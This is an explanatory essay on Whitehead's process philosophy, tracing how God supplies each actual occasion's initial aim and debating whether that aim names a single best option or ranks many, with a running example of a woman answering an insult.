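# Whitehead's divine lure and initial aims as influence by offering possibilities

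## What is an actual occasion, and why does Whitehead's system need a God?

Alfred North Whitehead (1861–1947) was an English mathematician and philosopher. With Bertrand Russell he wrote *Principia Mathematica*, an attempt to derive mathematics from logic. In 1924, aged 63, he moved to Harvard and turned to metaphysics. He called his system the philosophy of organism, but it is now usually called process philosophy. He set it out most fully in *Process and Reality* (1929), which grew out of lectures he gave in Edinburgh in 1927–28.

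Whitehead's God acts on the world by giving each momentary event an *initial aim*, roughly a ranking by value of what that event could become. The event then completes itself, and God neither decrees nor forces the outcome. Process theism, the family of views that grew from this idea and from the work of Whitehead's Harvard assistant Charles Hartshorne, therefore rejects creation out of nothing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Process Theism*, its God is the supreme creative power but shares creativity with everything else that exists.

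### A world made of moments

In *Process and Reality*, Whitehead holds that the final real things are momentary events, "drops of experience, complex and interdependent", rather than the lasting bodies and minds with which many philosophies start. He calls these events actual entities or *actual occasions*. At first he uses the two terms as synonyms, but on page 88 of the 1978 corrected edition he reserves "actual occasion" for events in time, so that God is an actual entity but not an occasion. Rocks, electrons and people are long chains or clusters of occasions that inherit a common pattern from one another.

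"Experience" here does not imply consciousness, which Whitehead thinks is rare. In Victor Lowe's reconstruction (*Whitehead's Metaphysical System*, 1951), Whitehead, with whom Lowe studied at Harvard, wanted one basic kind of actuality instead of two. He took a moment of experience as the model because it is the only kind of actuality that anyone knows from the inside. This large hypothesis commits him to some faint analogue of feeling in an electron. But the theory of initial aims depends on it, because a possibility can only attract something that feels.

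Whitehead's own everyday example is thirst. One moment in the experience of a thirsty person reading at a desk begins with many things already settled, such as the state of the mouth and throat, the last sentence on the page, and the warmth of the room. The moment takes account of each of them, which Whitehead calls *prehension*. A prehension is positive, and also called a *feeling*, if it takes something in, and negative if it shuts something out. Every prehension has a subject (the moment itself), an object, and a *subjective form*, which is how the subject feels the object. In this example, the moment feels the dryness with discomfort and barely feels the hum of the refrigerator.

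Thirst, though, is dryness felt together with the idea of quenching it, and the quenching is so far only a possibility. Whitehead calls pure possibilities *eternal objects*. Examples include a shade of green, a shape, courage, and a pattern of feeling. Each may or may not occur in a given occasion, and stays the same either way. Whitehead calls prehensions of actual entities physical and prehensions of eternal objects conceptual. Every occasion has both, and so has a *physical pole* and a *mental pole*, though in much of nature the mental pole is negligible.

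The moment's prehensions then have to become one experience, through a process called *concrescence*. They combine in phases, guided by a *subjective aim*, the occasion's own goal for what it will become. The process ends in one fully definite feeling, the *satisfaction*. Here that might be a strong wish for water, with the book and the room in the background. The moment is then over and has no further inner life, but the next moment has to take account of it, just as this one had to take account of the dry throat.

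Whitehead uses *creativity* to name the unending process in which "the many become one, and are increased by one." It exists only in the particular events that exemplify it and is not an agent. In Whitehead's scheme, even God is both a creature of creativity and a condition on it.

The past constrains each occasion heavily, since no occasion picks what it inherits, but Whitehead holds that the past always leaves something for the occasion to decide. Lowe concedes that many philosophers find this unintelligible. A subject is usually thought to exist before it experiences or decides anything, whereas Whitehead thinks the occasion comes into being by deciding what to be. This makes it hard to see how an occasion could choose its own starting goal, since it does not exist yet.

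### Why possibilities need a home

Whitehead brings God into the system because of a rule about explanation, the *ontological principle*, which requires the reason for anything to lie in some actual entity. He summarizes this as "no actual entity, then no reason". In his longer version, any condition that an occasion's becoming conforms to has its reason either in an actual entity in the world that occasion inherits or in the occasion itself, so laws and forms explain nothing on their own.

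Now apply this to the thirsty reader. The possibility of quenching makes a difference to the moment, so some actual entity must account for its presence. The past can do it in this case. Earlier occasions of drinking realized that possibility, and Whitehead has a rule (the "category of conceptual valuation") by which feeling an actual thing gives rise to a feeling of the form it embodies. But suppose the reader imagines a drink that nobody has ever mixed. No past occasion embodies it. One might answer that the imagination is only recombining old flavours, but then the combination is the new form, and its fitness for this particular thirst still wants explaining. Whitehead's argument on page 32, filled out with a step that the Whitehead Encyclopedia's *Whitehead's Natural Theology* supplies, goes like this:

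1. Possibilities that nothing in the world has realized are relevant to occasions, some more than others.
2. Relevance is a matter of how forms stand together, and forms stand together only within something actual.
3. No occasion in time can be that something, because every occasion needs relevant possibilities in order to occur at all.
4. So some actual entity outside time holds the possibilities together.
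5. There is only one such entity, because only one actuality could derive from no prior world and so have no such world to limit it.

Whitehead writes more bluntly on page 46 (reproduced in the *Contextual Index*, an online collection of his remarks on God) that "Everything must be somewhere", and by "somewhere" he means in some actual entity.

The Whitehead Encyclopedia lists six problems that God solves in Whitehead's system. Possibilities need a source, and they need an agent, since something merely possible cannot act. Something has to select the few possibilities relevant to an occasion from an infinity of irrelevant ones. There has to be a reason for order instead of chaos, and a reason why possibilities are already attractive or repellent when they reach an occasion. Every occasion also needs an initial aim. Because these problems are connected, the Encyclopedia argues, a single non-temporal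 entity can solve them all. It seems right to say "can" rather than "must", since the step from six problems to one entity rests on simplicity. Some critics argue that the system works without God altogether.

The argument depends mostly on its first two premises, which a nominalist, who thinks that only particular things exist, will reject. In *Whitehead's Doctrine of God*, the theologian John Cobb anticipates this objection and relies on Whitehead's definition of an eternal object as anything that one can recognize in thought without referring to some definite thing in the world. People do think of colours and shapes that way, but this shows only that such thoughts occur. It doesn't settle whether an unrealized pattern has to be somewhere when no one is thinking of it.

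Whitehead did not claim to have proved that God exists. He said he was trying to "add another speaker" to David Hume's *Dialogues Concerning Natural Religion*, the classic attack on such arguments, and called his system "confessedly inadequate".

### From a principle to an actual entity

He came to the argument in stages, and his God of 1925 would have failed the test he set in 1929.

Whitehead first argued for God in *Science and the Modern World* (1925). Cobb points out that the lectures behind the book, given that February, barely mentioned God and disparaged thinkers who leap from the order of nature to an ultimate reality. Whitehead added the chapter on God within a few months. Its argument starts from a puzzle about contingency. Neither the eternal objects nor the underlying activity of the world (the later "creativity") determines which eternal objects are realized, yet there is one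 actual course of events, with its own logic and causal order. Cobb's example is the number of dimensions, since nothing in the nature of possibility requires four, yet the world consistently has four. Value raises the same puzzle. Whitehead wrote that "restriction is the price of value," because nothing can be better or worse without some prior standard that grades the alternatives.

So something must impose limits, and Whitehead called it the *principle of limitation*, or of concretion, and identified it with God. He denied that any reason could be given for the limits God imposes, since reasons presuppose them. He made God the source of limits rather than of everything because a God who was the ultimate activity behind all events would be the author of their evil as well as their good. As the source of limits, God instead sets the standards that separate good from evil. According to Cobb,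 this pleased almost nobody, because secular philosophers never accepted the name "God" and most theologians wanted a God who was ultimate.

The problem with this version is its claim that God "is not concrete". If, as Whitehead later held, only actual entities are reasons, a God who isn't concrete can't limit anything. A year later, in *Religion in the Making* (1926), Whitehead made God an actual entity, one of three "formative elements" of the world along with creativity and the realm of forms. He never explained the change. Cobb guesses that Whitehead must have seen that only something actual could do the limiting, which fits the later principle well.

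The 1926 book also describes how the limiting works. God holds all possibilities together in thought, "graded in harmonious, relative subordination". Under Whitehead's two rules for this grading, anything new must keep some identity with what the occasion inherits and offer some contrast within that identity. A cool drink satisfies both rules for the thirsty reader. More dryness would offer no contrast, and a theorem about prime numbers would have no continuity with a dry throat.

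Whitehead already worried that the ordering might determine too much. He considers a complete determinism in which everything conforms to God's nature, and objects that the world contains evil, which would then conform to God's nature too. He therefore traces the world's disorder to formative elements other than God. God's role in the world is narrower: "He confronts what is actual in it with what is possible for it."

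Scholars dispute whether the God Whitehead described in 1926 also responds to events. *The "Kingdom of Heaven" and the Development of Whitehead's Idea of God* (Hosinski, 1987) reports that Lewis Ford finds only a timeless conceptual God in *Religion in the Making*, while David Ray Griffin replies that this reading distorts the text. Cobb reads the book much as Griffin does. The closing pages give Griffin and Cobb some support, since Whitehead writes there that each act enlarges or diminishes the "presentation of ideal values" with which God next meets the world.

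*Process and Reality* adds a point at which God influences each occasion. An occasion that makes itself needs a goal from the outset, and Cobb asks where that goal could come from. If it came from nowhere, any goal would be as likely as any other, and the order of the world would be luck. The Whitehead Encyclopedia rules out the preceding occasion as the source because a finished moment is only an object for its successors and has no living aim to pass on, though this is closer to a metaphor than to an argument. Whitehead answers that God is the "initial 'object of desire'" for every occasion and so starts off its subjective aim. How an occasion receives the aim is a further question. Whitehead writes that the initial aim leaves originality in the world "conditioned, though not determined".

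### The primordial nature

God fills this role through the *primordial nature*, which Whitehead defines as "the unconditioned conceptual valuation of the entire multiplicity of eternal objects". Unconditioned means that the valuation neither presupposes events nor is influenced by them, though events presuppose it. The primordial nature is complete and eternal. It is also unconscious, because Whitehead thinks that consciousness requires both conceptual and physical feeling, combined. It feels neither love nor hatred for what happens. Whitehead calls it "deficiently actual", since it is an abstraction from the whole of God.

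Whitehead's standard of valuation is intensity of experience, which is closer to an aesthetic standard than to a moral code. In a passage on page 105 from the *Contextual Index*, he writes that God's primordial purposes are "seeking intensity, and not preservation", and that God does not care whether an occasion is old or new in what it takes from its ancestry.

Cobb proposes a way for one unchanging valuation to give different guidance to a thirsty reader and to a passing electron. On his account, the eternal ordering covers every possible state of the world and, for each state, grades everything that could come next. In mathematical terms, it would be a fixed function that takes a situation and returns an ordering of possibilities for it. The *graded relevance* of possibilities therefore changes with each occasion's situation, even though the function stays the same. Whitehead does not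 spell this out, and Cobb mentions another interpreter, William Christian, who denies that there is any eternal ordering. But it is hard to see how else a timeless valuation could be specific enough to help anyone.

Whitehead insisted that God must not be an exception to metaphysical principles but "their chief exemplification". Lowe notes that he does not fully succeed. Ordinary occasions begin with physical feelings and, at least initially, derive their conceptual feelings from them. God has no past to feel, begins with conceptual feelings, and is expressly exempt from this rule. God does resemble ordinary occasions in having a physical side as well. This is the *consequent nature*, God's feeling of each event in the world as it finishes, joined to the primordial valuation.

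In *Process and Reality*, Whitehead complains that the Church "gave unto God the attributes which belonged exclusively to Caesar". He prefers the "Galilean" vision of a love that works slowly and does not rule. In *Adventures of Ideas* (1933), he traced the idea that the divine element in the world persuades rather than coerces to Plato's late thought, and ranked it among the greatest intellectual discoveries in the history of religion. His 1925 argument for a principle of limitation was not enough to support this idea, because such a principle might leave events no part in deciding what they become. Persuasion requires something that can respond, which Whitehead supplied with his theory of self-completing occasions.

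## How does God give an occasion its initial aim?

Suppose that a colleague tells Ruth, in front of a full meeting, that her report is amateur work, and she is about to answer. In Whitehead's terms, a person is a chain of very short occasions, so her answer will span many of them. According to Cobb, in *A Whiteheadian Doctrine of God*, Whitehead speculated that a minute of looking at something may contain as many as six hundred acts of experience, or about one every tenth of a second. The example here is one such occasion, after Ruth has taken in the insult and before she starts to speak.

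Whitehead's account of how such a moment gets its aim is scattered through *Process and Reality*, mainly on pages 224–225, 244–250 and 343–345. In outline, the moment inherits a settled past and feels God through those of God's valuations that bear on that past. From this it derives a valuation of its own, and then begins to make itself. Whitehead says on page 283 that the passage between these phases "is not in physical time". The moment happens as a whole, and calling one phase "earlier" means only that the later phases presuppose it.

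### The settled past

Each new moment takes in the past through physical feelings. The simplest kind feels one earlier occasion through one of that occasion's own feelings. If the earlier feeling was itself physical, Whitehead calls the new one a *pure* physical feeling, and it more or less re-enacts the old one. A tenth of a second ago Ruth felt heat in her face, and the new moment feels that heat again, with much of the same unpleasantness. It inherits her rising anger and her habit of answering sharply in the same way, and also the colleague's voice, though by a longer route through ear and nerve.

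This is the deterministic side of Whitehead's picture, and for simple occasions he compares it to the transfer of energy in physics. He also gives the everyday example that "we finish a sentence because we have begun it." Ruth's anger is already leading toward a retort in much the same way. In most of nature, little else happens. An occasion in an electron receives its feelings, confirms them and passes them on.

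An occasion inherits the past as many separate feelings, which have to become one. Whitehead's first rule for concrescence, the Category of Subjective Unity, requires that all the feelings in an unfinished occasion be capable of combining, because they belong to a single subject. He infers on page 224 that a feeling of the occasion's aim must be present from the first phase, to guide the others. In *Subjectivity in the Making*, a study of the order in which Whitehead wrote the parts of his book, Ford (1992) explains that the past can't supply this feeling because the aim has to unify everything the occasion inherits, so it cannot come from one inherited item or from several together. Whitehead would say that if a strong inherited feeling, such as Ruth's anger, took over and organized the rest, its strength would explain why it dominates but not why the moment aims at any unity at all.

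### Feeling God by way of a possibility

Whitehead's solution uses a second kind of physical feeling. A *hybrid* physical feeling also has another actual entity as its object, but it feels that entity through one of that entity's conceptual feelings, which are feelings of possibilities. Hybrid feelings don't have to involve God. Suppose a moment ago Ruth thought of a cutting remark about the colleague's own last report. She has not made the remark, so it is still only a possibility. The new moment feels the earlier one through that thought, so it inherits an idea as well as a mood.

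In Ford's reconstruction, Whitehead first devised hybrid feelings to explain how a living person can be both original and continuous. He then used them to address a difficulty about God. One occasion can feel another only when the other is finished, but God never finishes feeling new events. God's valuation of possibilities, however, is complete. If an occasion can feel God through that valuation alone, God's feeling of events does not have to be finished first.

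Whitehead says on page 247 that the occasion feels those of God's valuations that have some compatibility, "of contrast, or of identity", with what it inherits from the world. It doesn't feel a possibility that fits nothing in the situation. For example, Ruth could sincerely ask the colleague which part of the report he thinks is weak. This possibility has a good deal in common with what the moment inherits (the colleague, the report, the need to say something), and it contrasts with the anger.

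Ford finds this very puzzling. A newborn occasion cannot search through an infinity of divine valuations for the ones that suit it, and God cannot pick them out for it if the valuation is timeless and made without reference to events. The best reply is probably that nobody selects. Compatibility might filter God's valuations, much as a tuning fork in a noisy room responds only to its own note. This works better if, as Cobb proposes, the eternal valuation already contains a separate ordering for every possible situation, since the filter then only has to match a situation to its ordering. Ford objects that a God who fixed every response in advance only appears to respond, and he asks what process theism has then gained over the timeless God it was meant to replace.

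### From God's valuation to the occasion's own

So far, Ruth's moment has felt God's valuation as belonging to God. It now makes its own valuation by the Category of Conceptual Valuation, which holds that every physical feeling gives rise to a feeling of the form present in what is felt. Ruth's moment derives a feeling of heat, as a quality that could occur elsewhere, from the heat in her face. It also derives a feeling of the sincere question as something worth bringing about from its hybrid feeling of God. Whitehead writes on page 225 that this derived feeling reproduces the object and valuation of God's feeling, and he identifies it with the initial aim.

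On page 246, however, he says that the two feelings may differ in subjective form, which for conceptual feelings is valuation. So Ruth's moment must feel the same possibility God feels, but need not value it to the same degree. The passages are consistent if the first describes how the aim begins and the second describes what the subject may do with it. How far the two valuations can differ is a separate question.

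Whitehead usually holds that an occasion's physical pole comes first, but on page 224 he says that each occasion, like God, in one sense originates from its mental pole. Hybrid feelings allow him to keep both statements, because the occasion's first feeling of God is physical in having an actual entity as its object, while what it brings is mental. Ford thinks Whitehead inserted the lines that say this at a later stage, and takes the hybrid feeling and the aim to be a single feeling under two descriptions. He contrasts this with Jorge Nobo's view, which splits the occasion into an automatic process that receives the past and a subjective one that begins with the aim. Ford's reading seems preferable, because on Nobo's the occasion would have to receive and sort the past without an aim to guide it, which was the problem the aim was meant to solve.

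On page 244, Whitehead lists three effects of the aim. It sets the first gradations of relevance among possibilities. For Ruth's moment, the sincere question, a silence, a joke and the retort now matter to different degrees, and most other things hardly matter. (Whether the aim singles out one of these or ranks them all is the subject of the next section.) The aim also gives the moment its first valuations and its first "physical purposes". A physical purpose forms when an occasion joins a physical feeling to its valuation of the form in that feeling. If the valuation is upward, the feeling gains intensity, which Whitehead calls adversion. If it is downward, the feeling weakens or drops out, which he calls aversion.

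The third effect of the aim is to change how the past feels, in addition to adding something the past lacked. If God's aim values the retort downward, the anger that Ruth's moment inherited becomes a little fainter, and her curiosity about whether the colleague has a point becomes a little stronger.

Whitehead says that God and the actual world "jointly constitute" the character of this first phase, and that the subject is then the "autonomous master" of what follows. The aim begins with alternatives, which the occasion reduces to one coherent outcome through successive decisions. Whitehead ties responsibility entirely to this narrowing. Ruth's moment is therefore responsible for what it makes of the anger and the aim, though it chose neither.

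### Why Whitehead abolished a category

Whitehead had an earlier explanation of how new possibilities enter the world, and it made no use of God.

The fourth category only copies forms from the past, so by itself it would let Ruth's moment feel only responses that its past had already realized. Whitehead therefore added a fifth, the Category of Conceptual Reversion. After an occasion feels the forms in its past, it also feels neighbouring forms that are partly the same and partly different, and its aim at intensity through contrast governs how different they are. Suppose Ruth's past contains sincere questions about people's work and angry replies to insults, but no sincere question in reply to an insult. By reversion, that new response would arise out of the old ones.

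Whitehead's account makes an exception to Hume's principle that every idea copies some earlier impression. Hume had allowed an exception himself. He thought that someone who had seen every shade of blue but one could imagine the missing shade, but he dismissed the case as too singular to matter. Whitehead takes it to illustrate a general point, that a form which nothing in an occasion's past has realized can still attract the occasion's feeling because it is close to what the past contains.

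But what makes one unrealized form nearer than another? The missing shade seems to lie next to its neighbours on the scale, and the sincere question seems closer to Ruth's situation than a song would be. These are relations between forms, though, and the ontological principle says that forms alone are never the reason for anything. Whitehead admits on page 250 that his fifth category leaves the question unanswered. His replacement takes three steps:

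1. God has felt every possibility, including the sincere question in reply to an insult, and has ordered them all by relevance.
2. Ruth's moment feels God by way of that ordering, in a hybrid physical feeling.
3. By the fourth category, it derives from this a conceptual feeling of the same possibility.

A possibility that is new to the world now enters by the same rule that copies old ones, because it is new to Ruth and to everyone in her past but not to God. The fifth category is no longer needed, and Whitehead writes that it "is then abolished". Hume's principle now holds without exception, since every conceptual feeling derives from a physical feeling of something actual. In *A Whiteheadian Concept of God*, Wood presents the change as a simplification, since the system doesn't need a fifth category when the fourth will do.

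The abolished category of reversion is still on the official list on page 26, and Whitehead relies on it again within a few pages of abolishing it. Ford thinks Whitehead added the abolition to a chapter he had already written, and that he habitually left old passages standing and inserted new ones to steer the reader's interpretation. Cobb takes the episode as evidence that Whitehead often wrote without keeping in mind his own doctrine that God is an actual entity. The text can also be read as consistent. On page 247 Whitehead says that the exception to Hume's principle concerns only what the temporal world transmits, "leaving God out of account". Reversion might then survive as a description of how novelty looks to someone who ignores God.

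The change reduces an occasion's own contribution. Under the old category, Ruth's moment came up with the new response itself, but under the new account it receives the response and decides only how to value it and whether to adopt it. This is hard to reconcile with page 255, where Whitehead says that an occasion's autonomy is negligible unless reversion is producing new conceptual feelings in it with great energy. If reversion is really a feeling of God, then the occasions with the most autonomy are the ones that draw most on God for their ideas. Whitehead can fairly reply that supplying an option is different from choosing it. Still, abolishing the category gives God a larger part in events, since an occasion can now feel a new possibility only through God's ordering.

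### The aim as a proposition

Whitehead says that the initial aim is a conceptual feeling, and the object of a conceptual feeling is an eternal object. But eternal objects are completely general, so this doesn't explain how an aim can be for a particular occasion. "Sincere question in reply to an insult," for example, could apply to any occasion anywhere, and nothing in it specifies that *this* moment should become one.

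Cobb fills the gap with Whitehead's theory of propositions. For Whitehead, a proposition joins definite actual entities, its logical subjects, to an eternal object, its predicate. He calls propositions "tales that perhaps might be told about particular actualities". Their main role is to attract feeling, and judging whether they are true is a rare and special use. He points out that a theatre audience does not spend Hamlet's "To be, or not to be" speech deciding whether it is correct.

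In Cobb's reconstruction, God entertains a proposition about Ruth's moment, with the moment as its logical subject and the sincere question as its predicate. God feels this proposition with what Whitehead calls *appetition*, a desire that it should come true. The moment feels God through that feeling and, to some degree, takes over the desire, so it begins with a desire about what it will become. In the later chapter, Cobb says that "God's ideal for the occasion becomes the occasion's ideal for itself".

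Whitehead comes close to this on page 224, where he says that an unfinished phase has the unity of a proposition about its own feelings and the subject they will end in. He describes it as "a proposition seeking truth". But he doesn't say that God entertains propositions about occasions to come, or that the initial aim is a feeling of one. Cobb admits that he has gone "a little beyond" describing Whitehead's account.

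The extension conflicts with Whitehead's own definitions. The logical subjects of a proposition must be actual entities in the world of whoever feels it, and a physical feeling must pick them out. But Ruth's moment does not yet exist when God entertains the proposition about it, and God's primordial nature contains no physical feelings that could pick anything out.

In the later chapter Cobb accepts part of the consequence. He now says the aim comes from God as a whole, who takes account of events, and not from the primordial nature alone. This contradicts page 67, where Whitehead derives the aim directly from the primordial nature. In a second amendment, Cobb lets past occasions contribute aims too, such as a resolution Ruth made that morning to keep her temper. The first amendment looks hard to avoid if the aim is to be about this particular moment, but it only partly solves the problem.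 God can now feel everything that leads up to Ruth's moment, but can still pick out the moment only indirectly, as whatever is about to arise from those events.

### The aim and the standpoint

Cobb argues that the initial aim also fixes where and when the occasion happens. Every occasion occupies a definite region of space and time, called its *standpoint*. Whitehead holds that space-time can be divided in endless ways and that nothing in it determines where one occasion stops and the next begins. Cobb compares it to a sheet of paper, on which one can draw dividing lines anywhere.

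Cobb argues by elimination that the initial aim must determine which region a new occasion occupies. Past occasions have perished and cannot determine their successors' regions. The new occasion can't determine its own region either, because it makes all its decisions from a perspective it already has.

The standpoint determines what the occasion can feel. Whitehead suggests that the central thread of a person's experience perhaps wanders through the gaps of the brain. Ruth's moment would then last about a tenth of a second and occupy some small region there. If it came slightly earlier, the colleague's apologetic half-smile might not have reached it, and so would not be part of its past. Cobb concludes that by fixing the standpoint, God also determines exactly which other occasions this one will feel.

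Whitehead says on page 67 that the factors which decide the standpoint make up the first phase of the subjective aim, and page 283 supports this. On the next page, however, he mentions alternatives about the region that are "left over for immediate decision", which seems to give the occasion some part in the decision. Cobb calls this passage exceedingly confusing and follows page 283 instead. That is reasonable, because an occasion with no location has no means of deciding anything, but it still requires choosing one of Whitehead's passages over another.

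The standpoint also creates a circle. The aim that suits Ruth's moment depends on its past, its past depends on its standpoint, and its standpoint depends on its aim. Since the phases do not happen one after another in time, Whitehead could say that all three are settled together, like the unknowns in simultaneous equations. But something must still account for this solution rather than another, and on Cobb's reading only God can. The language of persuasion no longer fits here. An occasion may be able to make less of the sincere question than God would wish, but it cannot refuse its standpoint, because it does not exist before it has one.

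### The lure and Aristotle's object of desire

Whitehead uses the word *lure* for the rest of what the aim does. He defines a lure for feeling as the final cause, or purpose, that guides a concrescence. His example is the Battle of Waterloo. Napoleon lost, but the idea of his victory still affects people. Some imagine it, some dismiss it, and others feel only an obscure regret or satisfaction. In each case, a possibility makes a difference because someone feels it. The answer Ruth has not given affects her moment in the same way.

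On page 344 Whitehead calls God "the lure for feeling, the eternal urge of desire", and then quotes a passage from Aristotle's *Metaphysics* on how something can move other things without itself moving. Aristotle's answer is that objects of desire and thought do this, as when a glass of water draws a thirsty person across the room. Whitehead claims that the passage agrees with him exactly if "thought" and "opinion" are replaced with "conceptual feeling", including its valuation. He needs the substitution because thought suggests consciousness, and his lure has to work on electrons. Aristotle also says that desire follows from opinion and not the other way round, whereas in Whitehead's version it follows from valuation, so Ruth's moment wants to ask the question because it already feels the question as good.

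The primordial nature of Whitehead's God resembles Aristotle's unmoved mover in that no event affects it, but his God as a whole feels everything that happens. Two pages earlier, Whitehead lists the unmoved mover among the ideas that led theology astray. He also says God has a particular relevance to each occasion, so Ruth's moment and the colleague's next moment have different objects of desire.

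The comparison tends to hide another difference. The glass of water acts only as something wanted, but Ruth's moment has a *physical* feeling of God, and Whitehead also uses physical feelings to explain ordinary causation. Ford suspects that Whitehead first called them "causal feelings". The moment therefore feels the aim in the same kind of way as it feels the heat and the anger, and can no more avoid it than it can avoid them. If God's influence is gentler than the past's, the reason has to be that God provides a possibility the moment may or may not realize, while what comes from the past is finished fact.

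### An aim with nobody there to receive it

Whitehead's account doesn't require Ruth to be aware of her aim of staying calm, since conceptual feelings by themselves are unconscious. If she notices anything, it will probably seem to be an inclination of her own. More importantly, the aim is part of what brings this moment of Ruth into being. She has a long history as a person, but this moment of her did not exist beforehand to receive a suggestion. Whitehead says on page 244 that the aim "constitutes the autonomous subject in its primary phase".

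Ford's history of the text explains why Whitehead needed such a strong claim. Ford argues that Whitehead at first had each occasion start from its whole inherited past as a single unified whole, which gave the subject a basis. When he later divided that past into many separate feelings, the occasion had unity only at its end, and nothing coordinated the feelings before then. Whitehead solved this by making the aim a feeling that is present from the start and shapes all the others. On page 69, in a passage Ford considers late, Whitehead identifies the aim with the subject, writing that the aim "is the subject itself determining its own self-creation".

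Hosinski (2005), in *Whitehead and Existence as Participation in the Divine Life*, adds that the aim is also the occasion's first standard of value. Ruth's moment compares the question with the retort by a standard that came with the aim. People who take advice, by contrast, already have preferences of their own to test it against. The moment's nearest equivalent is what it inherits from the past. Her anger, her sharp habits and any resolution to keep her temper each have a strength of their own, and can pull against the aim or along with it. The moment can therefore set these inheritances against God's valuation, but it has no self that existed before the aim to add anything further.

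Whitehead allows on page 225 that God is in this sense the creator of each occasion, but warns that the phrase is misleading. God supplies the goal from which an occasion starts, but the creativity with which it makes something of that goal does not come from God's will. Hosinski thinks this account is not enough for a Christian. Following the theologian Langdon Gilkey, he treats creativity as God's own life, which God freely shares, and argues that real autonomy comes with the gift. He says the result is much the same in practice, since God can still only persuade. But Hosinski's God chose to give Ruth's moment its power to determine itself, whereas Whitehead's God could not have made the moment without some such power.

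## Does the initial aim name one best option or rank many?

Whitehead describes the initial aim in two ways that don't obviously fit together. On page 244 he calls it "the best for that impasse", which suggests a single option. But on page 224 he writes that the aim "starts with conditioned alternatives", and that the occasion gets it from God "with indeterminations awaiting its own decisions". Suppose Ruth's moment could lead to a sincere question about which part of her report is weak, to silence, or to a retort. If God's aim is only the best of these, it is presumably the question, and any other outcome fails to follow it. If the aim contains alternatives, God seems to be offering her the retort as well.

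Cobb put the problem as a dilemma. An aim at the best possibility should be quite specific, so any later change to it moves away from the ideal. But if the aim is indeterminate, it is hard to see how it points toward an ideal at all.

### An ideal and its neighbours

Cobb's solution is graded relevance. One possibility is ideal for the situation, and others close to it also suit the situation but fall short of the ideal. The occasion receives the whole graded set and chooses its outcome from it. The set is limited, because some minimum of order has to survive whatever the occasion does, but Cobb thinks it is wide enough that occasions can destroy higher kinds of order by choosing lesser possibilities. On this reading, Ruth's moment might receive the question as its ideal, silence as second best, and the retort as third, well below both.

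Whitehead's wording supports Cobb well. The aim sets "gradations of relevance" among possibilities, which requires more than one possibility. In a passage on page 31 from the *Contextual Index*, Whitehead also says that feeling God produces "a graduation of the relevance of eternal objects" for the occasion.

A further argument comes from the abolition of reversion, which left God as the only source of possibilities new to the world. Suppose Ruth answers the insult with a feeble pun that nobody has made before. If God supplied only the best option, her moment could take up that option or repeat something from its past, but it could not produce a new and inferior option like the pun. People do have bad new ideas, so God must supply poor options as well as the ideal.

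Does graded relevance remove the tension? It removes the contradiction, since "best" can describe the top of the ranking and "alternatives" the rest. However, if the ranking is complete, the occasion can only keep the ideal or move down from it, and every decision that changes the aim makes it worse. Cobb seems to accept this. In Cobb's *Man as Responsible Being*, a person's freedom to modify a goal includes the freedom to refuse the highest possibility on offer. But on page 224 Whitehead presents the occasion's decisions as finishing the aim, which is more than a chance to fall short of it. (Robert Neville's objection about freedom starts near this point.)

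Another reading of "indeterminations" leaves the occasion more to decide. On the same page, Whitehead mentions a proposition's "outstanding indeterminations as to its setting amid the details of the universe". These sound more like missing details than rival options. God's ideal for Ruth could be that she ask a sincere question, with her tone and how much anger she lets show left open. Her moment could then complete the ideal in several ways without falling short of it. Cobb can't easily adopt this reading, because he also holds that God's ordering applies to each situation "with perfect specificity". If God has ranked the tones of voice too, nothing is left open unless some of them rank equally.

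Ford (1981), in *The Divine Activity of the Future*, argues that an occasion needs the entire range of ways it could unify its past, not the single ideal that people often take the aim to be. God values each of these ways, for or against. Ford's range is wider than Cobb's because it includes everything the past allows, whereas for Cobb the aim itself limits the set to protect a minimum of order. On Ford's view, God would include the retort among the possibilities Ruth's moment receives, with an aversion attached to it.

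| Reading | What Ruth's moment receives from God | Standing of silence and the retort |
|---|---|---|
| One finished ideal | The question, complete in every detail | Available only if the past supplies them |
| One unfinished ideal | The question, with tone and wording open | Available only if the past supplies them |
| Cobb's graded set | The question as ideal, with lesser neighbours | Lower grades within the same set |
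| Ford's full range | Every reply the past allows, each with God's valuation | Included, with the retort valued negatively |

The graded readings fit the texts better, and only they can explain the feeble pun, but they still need one possibility to rank highest. Cobb notes that "aim" can mean a possibility, its realization, or the act of aiming, and thinks the ambiguity harmless. It matters a little here, because an occasion can feel several incompatible possibilities at once but can hardly aim at them all. If Ruth's moment felt the three replies as equally attractive, it would not yet have an aim.

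### What the ranking measures

Whitehead's standard is intensity of feeling, which he thinks depends on contrast. Two things form a *contrast*, in his sense, when an occasion feels them together as one object while each keeps its own character. His example is blue next to red, a contrast that no other pair of colours can repeat. A contrast among three or more things is more than the sum of the contrasts between its pairs, a doctrine he calls a commonplace of art.

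The opposite of a contrast is an incompatibility, in which keeping one thing means losing the other. Whitehead writes on page 223 that every condition is "intolerant of diversities" unless a web of other conditions turns its exclusions into contrasts. On its own, Ruth's anger drives out her curiosity about whether the colleague has a point. Asking a sincere question could let her feel both, with the anger making her care about the answer, and the moment would then contain more than either feeling alone could give it.

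The Whitehead Encyclopedia's *Cosmological and Civilized Harmonies* describes Whitehead's favourite example, the cathedral at Chartres. Its facades carry nearly four thousand statues, each with its own vigorous character, and all of them belong to one building. Blurring the differences between them would have weakened the whole.

Drawing on Whitehead's later book *Adventures of Ideas*, Cobb develops this standard and calls it *strength of beauty*. Beauty here belongs to experiences, so a painting is beautiful only in the sense that it can contribute beauty to a viewer's experience. Cobb also argues that intrinsic value exists only in single occasions while they are happening, so a meeting has no value for itself beyond that of the occasions that make it up.

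Cobb considers two simpler standards and rejects both. Pleasure fails because many people would sooner share an experience of pain with Socrates than one of contentment with a pig. Harmony fails because it is too easy to get. A wall painted in one pleasant colour is perfectly harmonious, but a great painting is far more beautiful because it brings into harmony many elements that could have clashed. Strength therefore has to count as well, and it has two components. *Massiveness* is the breadth and complexity of what an experience unifies. *Intensity* in the narrow sense is sheer magnitude, regardless of variety. (In *Process and Reality*, Whitehead uses "intensity" loosely for the whole of this.)

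We can try to rank Ruth's replies by this standard, though her moment can only begin one of them. If she goes numb and lets the insult pass, the silence resembles the painted wall, with little discord but little else. The retort would be intense but narrow, because her moment would achieve unity by excluding her curiosity and the colleague's apologetic half-smile. The question would unify the most elements. For this moment alone, the order is probably question, retort, silence, since Cobb thinks a strong experience is preferable to a trivial one even if it is considerably less harmonious.

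But the aim also includes the occasion's relevant future. A retort may turn the meeting into a quarrel and make many later moments narrower for both Ruth and the colleague. Counting those moments probably moves silence up to second place. Someone who gave less weight to the future could use the same standard to rank an angry answer above a polite silence, so the standard does not favour good manners as such.

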